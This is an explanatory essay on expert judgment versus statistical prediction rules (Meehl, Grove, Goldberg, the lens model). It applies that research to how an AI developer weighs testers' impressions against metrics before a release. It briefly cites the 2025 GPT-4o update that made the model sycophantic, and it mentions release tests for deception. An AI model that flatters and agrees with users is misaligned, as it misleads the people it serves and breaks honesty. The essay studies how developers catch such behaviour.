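# Expert Judgment versus Statistical Rules, and How to Weigh Testers' Impressions of AI Models

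## Impressions, metrics and two ways of reaching a verdict

Experts and statistical rules can both be used to turn evidence into a prediction. To judge whether a prisoner will keep to the terms of parole, a psychiatrist can read his file and form a view. A clerk can instead count the favourable facts in the file and look up how often earlier prisoners with that count succeeded. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the 1920s, and a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl prompted decades of further work. Companies that build AI models now face a similar choice. Before releasing a new model, a developer collects test scores and asks experienced staff to try it. Sometimes the scores are good but the staff say something is wrong. The developer must then decide whether to release the model, as OpenAI had to in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

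In such a case, the staff usually complain about the model's character, meaning its stable tendencies in behaviour, such as how honest it is, how much it flatters and whether it oversteps its instructions. A tester's impression is their overall sense of that behaviour after using the model, formed without a scoring procedure. A formal metric is a score from a fixed test.

### Holistic judgment and mechanical rules

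*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) classifies prediction methods by how they combine the evidence once it has been collected. In the clinical method, a person thinks the evidence over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure produces the conclusion, so anyone who applies it to the same evidence gets the same answer. The word "clinical" comes from the early studies, which were of psychologists and psychiatrists, but parole boards and admissions committees use the method too. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) calls the clinical method "holistic", which is a more natural term for a software company.

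In holistic judgment, an expert combines the evidence in their head. A mechanical rule, which older writers call "actuarial", combines it with an equation, a table or a count. Grove and Meehl include equations with carefully fitted weights, but also plain sums and even an arbitrary cut-off on a single score. A clerk can apply such a rule by hand, without a computer. A committee with twenty spreadsheets is still judging holistically if its members reach their verdict by discussion.

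Theodore Sarbin set the two methods side by side in a study he published in 1943. The task was to predict the first-quarter grades of 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. Extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* give the set-up. For the mechanical prediction, a clerk took two numbers for each student and put them into an equation of this form:

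predicted grade = a + b₁ × (rank in high school class) + b₂ × (college aptitude score)

The weights a, b₁ and b₂ came from an earlier group of students, so nothing about the 1939 class had gone into them.

Five counselors at the university's counseling bureau made the holistic predictions. Four held doctorates, and all had considerable experience with students. For each student, they had the clerk's two numbers, notes from a preliminary interviewer, scores on an inventory of vocational interests, a personality inventory, further tests of aptitude and achievement, and an eight-page form on which the student described things such as siblings, hobbies, the books at home and whether there was a quiet place to study. One of the five then interviewed the student before classes began and predicted the grade on an eight-point scale.

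The criterion, the outcome used to score the predictions, was the grades the students went on to get. A method's validity is how closely its predictions track the criterion, usually expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the women, the counselors reached .69 and the equation .70, essentially a tie. For the men, the counselors reached .35 and the equation .45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for. For the men, that share is about 12% for the counselors and 20% for the equation, which is the gap of 8 percentage points that Grove and Meehl report.

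The gap between the two methods for men may be weak evidence of a real difference. Grove and Meehl call it significant, but in 1954 Meehl had found no significant difference between the methods. His earlier reading seems safer, because with 73 people, a correlation of .35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .13 to .54, a range that easily includes .45. The counselors showed no visible advantage for either sex, though they had all the clerk's information and much more.

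### Collecting evidence and combining it

One of the two inputs to Sarbin's equation was the student's high school rank, which summed up several years of teachers' marks and was not a psychological test. His result therefore doesn't simply show that tests predict better than interviews. Grove and Meehl complain that critics of statistical prediction keep confusing the kind of evidence with the method of combining it. A psychologist can interpret test scores by intuition, and a formula can include facts from a life history.

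Reaching a verdict takes two steps, collecting the evidence and combining it, and each step can rely on human judgment or on a fixed procedure. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) lays out a classification that the psychologist Jack Sawyer based on this distinction in 1966. It has four basic combinations, plus a row for predictions that use evidence collected in both ways. The examples below apply Sawyer's category names to the case of Sarbin's students.

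| | Combining in the head | Combining by rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting by human judgment** | *Pure clinical*: an interviewer talks to the student and predicts a grade | *Trait ratings*: the interviewer rates diligence, confidence and so on, and a formula turns the ratings into a grade |
| **Collecting by fixed procedure** | *Profile interpretation*: a counselor studies test scores and records and predicts a grade | *Pure statistical*: an equation takes in the scores and records |
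| **Both** | *Clinical composite*: a counselor weighs interview and scores together | *Mechanical composite*: an equation takes in interview ratings and scores |

Sarbin's clerk belongs under "pure statistical" and his counselors under "clinical composite". Nobody in the study tried the mechanical composite, an equation with a rating from the interview as a third input. So the interviews may have contained nothing useful about grades, or the counselors may have learned something from them but lost it when they weighed it against everything else. Kuncel and colleagues read earlier reviews as favouring the second kind of explanation in general, that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining many pieces of it into a decision.

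A study among the extracts from Meehl's book separates the two steps more cleanly, because the same people did both. Skilled readers of case files rated each case on several fairly complex factors, using records of first interviews. Scores from a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated .62 with later ratings of the cases' progress, and .52 when the researchers applied the formula to 47 new cases. The readers also predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, but those predictions had no validity, and the three readers did not agree with one another. In this one study, which had a small sample, the readers' perceptions were useful only when a formula combined them.

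A formula can use vague ratings as inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists rated every item, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman set the weights by hand, guided by earlier studies. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff judging in conference. The staff also rated the outcomes at a meeting, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this, if anything, raised the staff's measured accuracy.

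Robert Holt, a psychologist who defended clinical judgment, thought the whole classification misleading. In a 1970 article that Pederson summarises, he argued that judgment enters at every stage, because somebody has to choose the criterion, guess which traits matter and pick the instruments. He was right about that. An equation for predicting grades includes high school rank because someone thought it might matter, and it leaves out whatever nobody thought of. But Holt's point is about who designs the rule, and it does not settle Meehl's question of who should combine the evidence on the next student once the rule exists.

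### What a developer knows before release

AI developers have their own versions of the interview and the aptitude test. OpenAI describes several in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a public account of its review process. Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user.

Evaluation sets are the nearest thing to an aptitude test. The developer gives the model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers by a fixed method. OpenAI has evaluation sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and other areas, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Its safety evaluations work similarly and mostly concern harm that a malicious user might try to do with the model's help.

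Automated audits cover behaviour that is hard to capture in single prompts. A program, often a language model, plays the user in many conversations, and a separate language model, called the model judge, scores the transcripts according to written instructions.

Later, once OpenAI thinks the new model may be an improvement, it runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. It then compares how often each group gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers people prefer when they see two side by side, and how much they use the product.

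Hands-on testing of an AI model resembles an interview. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend a good deal of time with each new model to check whether it behaves as the company intends. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and admits they involve some "judgment and taste". Red teaming is also hands-on but has a narrower aim, with people inside and outside the company trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

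Each kind of evidence has a row in Sawyer's table. None has a column until somebody decides how to use it.

| Evidence | How the developer collects it | If a meeting combines it in the head | If a rule combines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sets | Fixed procedure | Managers look over the scores and form a view | Every score must clear a threshold |
| Automated audits | Fixed procedure, with a model judge as scorer | Managers read a summary and some transcripts | The rate of bad transcripts must stay under a limit |
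| Small user experiments | Fixed procedure, applied to users' own reactions | Managers decide whether users "like" the model | The approval rate must not fall below the old model's |
| Hands-on testing | Human judgment | Managers hear that the model "feels wrong" and weigh it | Testers rate set traits on a scale, and the average counts |

Two of the placements are approximate. A thumbs-up is a small holistic judgment by a user who may not be able to say why the answer pleased them, and only the counting is mechanical. A model judge reads a conversation and scores it much as a human rater would, and it may score the same transcript differently on a second reading. It goes in the mechanical row because the developer applies the same instructions to every transcript. According to Pederson, Sawyer thought of collection as a continuum.

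The rows separate metrics from impressions, and the columns separate rules from holistic judgment. These two distinctions are easy to mix up. A manager who scans twenty good scores and concludes that the model is fine has made a holistic judgment, even though every item on the page was a metric. But if ten testers each rate the model's flattery from one to five and a rule uses the average, their impressions are inputs to a mechanical procedure, as the psychiatrists' ratings were for Wittman. Grove and Meehl expressly allow such inputs, including even a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". Sarbin's result therefore bears on what to do with testers' reports, and is no argument for ignoring them.

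Release processes use both ways of reaching a verdict. OpenAI describes its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that it does not release a model that fails them, which is a simple cut-off rule. At the time of that account, it used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch, so people had to decide what a poor result meant.

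### Override, supplement and yield

Suppose the metrics favour release and several testers object. Practitioners often respond to such conflicts by saying they use both methods. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of dental school admissions. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. A developer with a finished model is in the same position and has three policies to choose from.

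The developer can let the impression override the metrics. An override is a person's decision to depart from what a rule recommends, so here the developer holds the model back even though its scores meet the standard for release. A team can also override in the other direction, for example by shipping a model it has grown fond of despite a failed evaluation. An override requires a rule to depart from, so if the company has never settled which scores would be good enough, the people in the meeting are judging holistically, even if they call it an override.

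It can let the impression supplement the metrics, so that the testers' view counts as one more piece of evidence in the verdict. Sawyer calls this a composite, and it can be of either kind. The managers may weigh the objections against the scores in their heads, or they may agree beforehand that, say, low marks from three testers out of ten count as much as one failed evaluation. Without such an agreement, "supplement" means only that the managers use both, and they have not settled in advance what to do when the two disagree.

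Or it can follow the metrics and release the model despite the tester's impression. The impression can still inform later evaluations. Grove and Meehl distinguish making a decision from what they call the discovery phase, when a formula can be improved by adding the kinds of data that clinicians say they used in the cases where they outperformed it. Similarly, a tester's suspicion that a model flatters people can lead to a flattery test for the next release, though this won't help people who use the current one.

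Choosing among these policies on evidence would require an outcome to check the judgments against. Sarbin had one, since every student in his sample enrolled and got grades, including those the counselors had expected to do poorly. Developers have more trouble getting one. When a developer holds a model back because its testers are uneasy, the public never uses it, and nobody finds out whether the testers were right.

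## The record of statistical rules against experts

Parole boards have an advantage over AI developers because they find out how the people they release behave. In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, based on the outcomes of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons. Grove and Meehl know of no earlier study that compared expert judgment with a statistical rule for predicting behaviour. Burgess used 21 objective facts about each offender, such as age, the nature of the crime and sentence, and the number of previous offences. Expert opinion had determined which facts counted in an offender's favour and which counted against him. Burgess gave all the facts equal weight and added them up.

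Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. They were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success on parole but much less accurate at predicting failure. They also made no prediction for a sizable fraction of the men, whereas the count produced one for everybody.

Some of this pattern may come from how readily the psychiatrists predicted success. A judge who leans towards predicting success will catch most of the successes and miss most of the failures, however well he can tell the men apart. Still, the psychiatrists gained only a little in spotting successes and lost a lot in spotting failures. They also left some men undecided, which should have made their results look better if those men were the hard cases.

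The crudeness of Burgess's count was partly a strength. When a statistician fits an equation's weights to one group of people, the weights partly reflect chance features of that group, so the equation predicts less accurately for the next group. Researchers call this drop in accuracy shrinkage. It hardly affected Burgess's count, because he had a very large sample, took his list of factors as given and fitted no weights.

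Wittman's 1941 scale for electroshock patients, which added up psychiatrists' ratings with weights set by hand, produced a much wider gap. The scale was more accurate than the psychiatric staff in all five outcome categories. Among patients who ended up "much improved", the scale was right about 86% of the time and the staff about 41%. For "improved" the figures were 75% and 36%, and for "slightly improved" 46% and 34%. Weighting each category by its number of patients gives about 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff over all 343 patients. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41% of the time, so the staff's conference added very little. Few later comparisons show a gap nearly as wide, so Wittman's is a poor guide to how much a rule usually improves on expert judgment.

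### Meehl's review of 1954

Meehl found about 20 such comparisons for *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), including Sarbin's study of college grades. The statistical method did as well as the experts or better in every one, although many of the equations were far from the best possible. Meehl originally scored one study, by Hovey and Stauffacher, as a win for the clinicians. A year later the statistician Quinn McNemar showed that its significance test used inflated figures, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie.

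Meehl's 1954 book caused a good deal of anxiety among clinicians, many of whom ran their own comparisons in response. Over the following decades, clinicians and statistical rules did about equally well in roughly two fifths of studies, and the rules did significantly better in the rest. Grove and Meehl write that it became "almost impossible" to design a study that the clinician would win. Meehl took the same view in his preface to the 1996 edition, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

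A tally of wins can mislead because statistical significance depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the gap between rules and experts. A large study can turn a trivial difference into a win, and a small study can miss an important one. Measuring how much better the rules were required putting all the results on one scale.

### The Minnesota meta-analysis

William Grove and four colleagues at the University of Minnesota looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a health-related matter and reported how at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction had turned out. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. The outcomes included diagnoses, success in training, violence, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms, and the judges' experience of the task ranged from none to many years. Grove and Meehl summarised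 the results in 1996, and Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full account in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

The rules for leaving studies out were meant to keep the contest fair:

- Both methods had to predict for the same people, since otherwise one method might have had the easier cases.
- Grove's team dropped some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the rule had to predict for everyone. Where "maybe" clearly meant an intermediate level of certainty, the team scored it as a point between yes and no.
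- The two methods had to have the same information, or one had to have a subset of what the other had. A study in which the clinician knew x and y and the rule used y and z was out.
- A study had to report a number for each method's accuracy. A bare statement that the two did not differ significantly was not enough.

The last requirement probably raised slightly the share of studies that the rules won, because it excluded studies that reported only "no significant difference," which were likely to be ties.

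The team then converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale on which zero means equal accuracy and positive numbers mean the rule was more accurate. For each study, they took the median gap over all possible pairs of a clinical and a mechanical prediction, so that one lucky formula out of thirty could not make the study count as a win for formulas. They called a gap of at least .1 in either direction decisive and anything smaller a tie. Grove and Meehl admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It corresponds to hit rates of 50% against 60%, or correlations with the outcome of .50 against .57. In Sarbin's study, the gap is about .12 for the men and .02 for the women, so if the team used only those two pairs, the median was about .07 and the study counted as a tie.

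Grove and Meehl report that 64 of the 136 studies favoured the rule, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the expert. Later writers often cite the 2000 paper for a split of 63, 65 and 8, but the choice of analysis matters more than this difference of one study. According to Grove and colleagues, the rule was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the expert in 6% to 16%. The count of 64 to 8 is 47% and 6%, the end of each range that most favours rules. At the other end, the rule would have been substantially more accurate in about 45 studies and the expert in about 22.

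Even that version is hard to reconcile with the two methods being equally good. If they were, the decisive studies would split about evenly between them.

Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight exceptions would reveal a field in which experts do better, but they found no common subject, type of clinician or other obvious link. They attribute the exceptions to chance, since a few odd results will turn up among 136 studies, and to the experts in those eight often having more information than the rule. They concede that someone who already favours informal judgment could instead conclude that it works better in a small minority of settings. Without a pattern, though, nobody could identify those settings in advance, so the exceptions are little use to a decision-maker.

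### What "about 10% more accurate" means

Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of statistical rules at about 10%. People often quote that figure without saying whether it means a relative improvement or percentage points. If clinicians are right in 50 cases out of 100, a rule that is 10% more accurate in relative terms is right in 55, and one that is ten percentage points more accurate is right in 60. The figure is also an average over studies with very different gaps, including ties and studies in which the experts did better.

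A second large review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), reached a similar figure. It took 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, found by searching 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. Statistical methods were "somewhat" more accurate overall. In the most stringent set, with 48 effect sizes, the increase in accuracy was 13%. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, where the data came from, the kind of formula and how much information the clinicians had.

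A companion paper on clinicians' experience, also called *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, suggests what such a percentage means. It found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate by d = .12, or 12% of a standard deviation, and described this as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%. A common way of converting d into success rates turns .12 into 53% for one group and 47% for the other, and 53 is about 13% more than 47. If Ægisdóttir and colleagues calculated their 13% in the same way, which seems likely for two papers from one project, the rule's advantage was about six more correct predictions in every hundred.

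That advantage matters more when there are more predictions to make. A parole system that decides 3,000 cases would get about 180 more right by using a rule. A company that makes five release decisions a year would need more than three years, on average, to get one more right. The average advantage is therefore a modest reason to prefer a rule for rare decisions, unless the advantage in that setting is unusually large.

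### Experience, training and interviews

Experienced clinicians did not close the gap with statistical rules. Once Grove and Meehl took account of how well clinicians and rules did in a given study, the clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the rule. Years of schooling made no real difference either. The companion paper, which covers 75 studies and 4,607 clinicians, found a small gain in accuracy from experience. The two findings are compatible, because experience can make clinicians slightly more accurate and still leave them less accurate than a formula.

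The type of rule mattered more. Linear equations with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did somewhat less well. "Configural" formulas, in which one factor changes the effect of another, come closest to what clinicians say they do. They also seemed to have an advantage, but most of it came from a 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg that compared novices and experts with an extremely large number of formulas for reading a personality test. Without that study, their advantage over other formulas shrank to about two percentage points in the hit rate.

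Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included clinical interviews. Because formulas can use interview ratings too, this could mean either that interviews made the clinicians worse or that they made the formulas better. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that meeting a candidate could harm assessors' judgment, because they may give too much weight to the candidate's manner when it has nothing to do with later performance, but they leave this possibility for others to test.

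This may be the most uncomfortable result for a company that tests AI models, because hands-on testing is much like an interview. The evidence is indirect, since studies with interviews differ from studies without them in other ways, and AI models differ from patients. Still, the company can't assume that direct contact makes a tester's overall verdict more accurate, even if the tester learns a lot from it.

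### Job performance and grades

The Minnesota team included studies of students and employees but did not analyse them separately. Kuncel and colleagues did so in 2013, using 25 samples from 17 studies. Where a study offered several pairs of predictions, they chose the pair in which the expert and the formula had the most similar evidence, and they never allowed the formula more evidence than the expert. The table below gives the average correlations between each type of prediction and later outcomes. The last column converts the gap between expert and formula to the scale that Grove and Meehl used, where .1 marks a decisive difference.

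| Outcome | Rule | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 | .18 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 | .07 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 | .14 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | .47 | .46 | .01 |

For job performance, .44 is more than 50% higher than .28. Kuncel and colleagues calculate what this means for an employer who hires three applicants in ten. Testing applicants increases the share of hires who prove acceptable, but the employer loses about a quarter of that increase when experts combine the results in their heads instead of using a statistical rule.

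Shrinkage is a bigger worry here than it was for Burgess, because many of the formulas were regression equations that researchers had fitted to the same small groups they then scored. In one sample of 35 employees from a 1974 study by Huck, an equation with six kinds of input correlated .78 with job performance, compared with .35 for the assessors. With so few people, a good part of that .78 is probably chance. Kuncel and colleagues corrected the equations in two ways. One correction estimates how well an equation would do with the best weights for the whole population. The stricter one estimates how well it would do on a new group with its existing weights. With the stricter correction, the equations' advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes but did not reverse.

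In one study in the collection, by Robertson and Hall (1964), experts clearly did better than the formula. Faculty members' ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with later achievement, while the formula's predictions correlated .54. That study accounts for much of the near tie in the last row, where the experts' figure is based on only 161 students.

### Reoffending and violence

Courts and prisons now use many formal tools to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and psychologists have generally defended them with the evidence above. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an overview for forensic psychologists, notes that Ægisdóttir and colleagues found statistical rules had a larger advantage in predicting violent or criminal behaviour (17%) than in predictions overall.

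The evidence for this claim was weaker than many people assumed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews of risk assessment and found that none directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment, meaning an expert's opinion formed without a set procedure. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws that created a high risk of bias. Many measured a stand-in for expert opinion, such as a legal or administrative decision. A judge may release a prisoner for reasons other than believing him harmless, so the prisoner's reoffending does not show that the judge predicted wrongly.

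Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) later made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. They registered their methods in advance, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results, and included only studies that directly tested both the tools and unstructured judgments. They found 31 such studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did, so this stronger test supported the earlier conclusion for reoffending and violence. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and it held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

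The 2025 analysis does not separate the effect of collecting information from the effect of combining it. A tool lists which facts to collect and then adds them up. An assessor without a tool chooses what to look at and weighs it mentally, so the tool's advantage may come from either step.

Work on structured professional judgment in forensic psychology suggests that much of the gain comes from collecting information in a structured way. The assessor rates each item on a list of evidence-based risk factors, then gives an overall risk rating based on their own judgment rather than a formula. According to Palo Alto University, Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found that these overall ratings predicted about as well as actuarial tools. Singh, Grann and Fazel reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from 68 studies with 25,980 participants.

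This counts somewhat against the view that experts go wrong mainly when they combine evidence, because here they combine it in their heads and appear to lose no accuracy. Rating each factor first may keep the final judgment close to what adding up the ratings would have given. The ties are also weaker evidence than they seem, because these reviews pool different tools tested on different populations, which can hide a real difference between methods.

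None of these methods predicts violence very well. The Palo Alto overview describes a 2012 review by Fazel, Singh and others, in which 41% of the people whom tools for violent offending classed as high risk went on to offend violently, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. A tool can be more accurate than an unaided psychiatrist even when most of the people it classes as high risk do not go on to offend violently.

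### Medicine

Doctors do better against statistical rules than psychologists do. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers rules that help a doctor decide whether a patient has a particular disease. It found few studies, and in those the rules were rarely superior to the doctor's judgment. Usually one method ruled out the disease in more patients and missed more cases as a result. The review suggests that the two methods differ mostly in their threshold for calling a patient ill, and that the better choice depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. Burgess's psychiatrists may have differed from his count partly because they used a different threshold.

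Grove and colleagues, by contrast, found that rules had an advantage regardless of the judgment task, and the 136 studies they analyzed included medical diagnoses. Both findings can be true if rules are better on average but their advantage in diagnosis is small, since a handful of studies could easily fail to detect a small advantage. Doctors may also notice signs that the rule leaves out.

*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a systematic review of 34 studies with 33,657 patients, examined surgeons' gut estimates of how operations would turn out. The surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die, but they consistently overestimated the risk, and scoring tools generally outperformed them. A rule can easily correct consistent overestimation. If the actual risk is regularly 10% when a surgeon estimates 20%, a table of past estimates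 and outcomes can be used to adjust the next estimate while keeping the surgeon's knowledge of who is at greater risk.

### Objections to the comparisons

In most of the 136 studies, the clinician had all the information the rule had and more, and the rule never had more than the clinician. Critics have long complained that the comparisons were unfair, but on information, at least, any unfairness seems to have favored the experts. Grove and Meehl argue that this bias matters only when the clinician wins, since having more evidence cannot explain losing.

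The argument assumes that more evidence does no harm, and their own meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt this. If interviews mislead clinicians, those who had an interview as well as test scores were at a disadvantage, and part of the gap comes from the extra information. The best reply is that Kuncel and colleagues still found a gap after matching the information as closely as the original studies allowed. Extra information may explain some of the gap but can't explain all of it.

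Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties for the rule, because a formula is usually cheaper than a professional. That was a reasonable assumption for Sarbin's university, which had a clerk, an equation and thousands of applicants. But when someone first has to build the rule by collecting past cases and finding out how each one ended, a tie favours the rule only if there are enough decisions to justify the work. An AI developer with a handful of past releases therefore has a much weaker case for using a rule, even if the rule would be exactly as accurate as its staff.

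Another objection is that researchers asked experts for predictions that were not part of their normal work. A counselor may be good at advising students without ever having had to guess their grades on an eight-point scale. This objection has some merit, but the advantage of rules does not depend on the judges being inexperienced. Some judges in the Minnesota studies had many years of experience with the same task, and the experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies knew the jobs and organisations involved. Years of experience are only a rough measure of practice, however. A psychiatrist can spend decades making predictions without finding out whether they were right, and his long career would then be little evidence of how well a person could learn to predict.

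The most serious problem is the quality of the studies, both those that test the tools themselves and those that compare them with unaided judgment. According to Palo Alto University, Singh, Grann and Fazel found in 2013 that designers who tested their own risk tools reported about twice the predictive validity that independent researchers did. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest. A designer's comparison could therefore exaggerate the tool's lead over unaided judgment.

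Reviewers can also misreport old studies. Kuncel and colleagues list interviews and personality tests among the inputs to Sarbin's equation, but Grove and Meehl say it used neither. This possible error does not change the correlations. Kuncel and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may have left some results unpublished, and suspect that, given common practice, this would favour the rules. The 2025 analysis of reoffending is the strongest answer to worries about study quality, because the rules kept their advantage when the researchers accounted for the risk of bias. Nobody has yet shown the same for hiring or university admissions.

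## Consistency and noise in expert judgment

Many of the rules in these comparisons had an advantage over the experts because a statistician had fitted the rules' weights to past outcomes. Lewis Goldberg, who ran the large 1965 comparison of formulas for reading a personality test, removed that advantage in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He asked whether a rule copied from an expert's judgments, with no information about outcomes, could predict better than the expert.

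He had in mind people like a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who talks to callers and estimates how likely each one is to attempt suicide. The psychologist seldom learns what callers went on to do, so nobody can fit an equation to the outcomes. Suppose his estimates correlate .40 with whether callers attempt suicide. He gets bored, tired and distracted, so he judges the same facts differently on different days. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the caller and can only make his estimates worse. If someone could remove them and keep his general approach, his accuracy should rise even without better data.

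Researchers call this kind of unwanted variation "noise." A judge may vary from one occasion to the next, and different judges may disagree about the same case. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy samples at different times had a correlation of only .61. In another study it cites, experts' estimates of how long the same software task would take varied by 71%.

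### A model of each clinician

Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. All 861 patients had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and placed each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. This gave him 11 weights, which he called the psychologist's model. He then used the weights to calculate a new rating for every patient and compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses. He didn't use the diagnoses to fit the weights, so each model could reflect only how that psychologist used the scores.

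Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnosis and the typical model's .31. The most accurate psychologist reached .39 and the most accurate model .43. These gains are small, but in the four cases where the psychologist did better, the difference was at most about .01.

Goldberg also tested the models on patients whose ratings he had not used to build them. With weights fitted to half the patients, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of comparisons. With weights fitted to a tenth of the patients, about 86 people, it was more accurate in 72%. In a separate test on the 200 patients from one clinic, he fitted the 11 weights to 33 patients, and the models were more accurate in 62%. A statistical model of an expert therefore needs a fair number of cases, more than a developer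 with ten past releases has.

Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians at the time believed that psychosis showed up in patterns among the MMPI scores, which adding up the scores would miss. If the psychologists were reading such patterns well, a weighted sum would have done worse than they did.

Noise was probably most of what Goldberg's models removed from the psychologists' ratings, but Kahneman and Klein's claim in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that it is the only plausible explanation of his result is a little too strong. A weighted sum removes random variation, but it also removes any consistent habit that doesn't fit a weighted sum. If a psychologist always gave a higher rating when two particular scores were both high, and the combination had no predictive value, the model would be more accurate for leaving it out. Such habits probably had little effect, because Goldberg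 reports that in earlier research, weighted sums predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own repeated ratings did.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained when a model will be more accurate than its original by using the lens model, a framework that psychologists took from Egon Brunswik. It treats the outcome and the expert's judgment as two things that both depend on the same cues, meaning the observable facts about a case. A researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the expert's judgments. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, the equation is:

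r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **r** is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome.
- **Rₑ** is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is from those cues (the "e" stands for environment).
- **Rₛ** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them (the "s" stands for subject). Noise lowers it, and so do consistent habits that a weighted sum can't capture.
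- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is 1 when the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, so it measures whether the judge's departures from a weighted sum match the outcome's departures.

When a model of the judge replaces the judge, the cues predict the ratings perfectly, so Rₛ is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the model's validity is G × Rₑ.

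Suppose Rₑ is .6, Rₛ is .7, G is .9 and C is 0. The judge's validity is .9 × .6 × .7, or about .38, and the model's is .9 × .6, or .54. The model uses the judge's own cues and weights, so the whole gain comes from applying the weights the same way every time.

When C is positive and the expert rates a case higher than the expert's own weights imply, the outcome also tends to be higher than the best weights imply. This means the expert has valid information that the linear model lacks. The expert may have noticed a relevant fact that isn't on the researcher's list of cues, or may have correctly read a pattern in which one cue changes the meaning of another. Replacing the expert with a model removes this knowledge along with the noise.

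In the example, the two square roots are .8 and about .71, so the C term adds about .57 × C to the judge's validity. With a C of .17, the judge's validity would be about .48, still below the model's .54. The judge would do better than the model only if C exceeded about .28. An expert can therefore have real insight that the model lacks and still be less accurate.

In Goldberg's study, the best possible weights for the 11 scores gave a correlation of .46 with the diagnosis. The typical psychologist's imperfect weights (G was .68) lowered this to .31, and inconsistency (Rₛ was .77) lowered it further to .24. A C of .08 added back about .05. Because the psychologists saw only the scores, that .08 must come from patterns among the scores or from chance. So in this famous demonstration of noise in expert judgment, poor weights reduced accuracy about twice as much as inconsistency did.

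### Experts, novices and the advantage of the model

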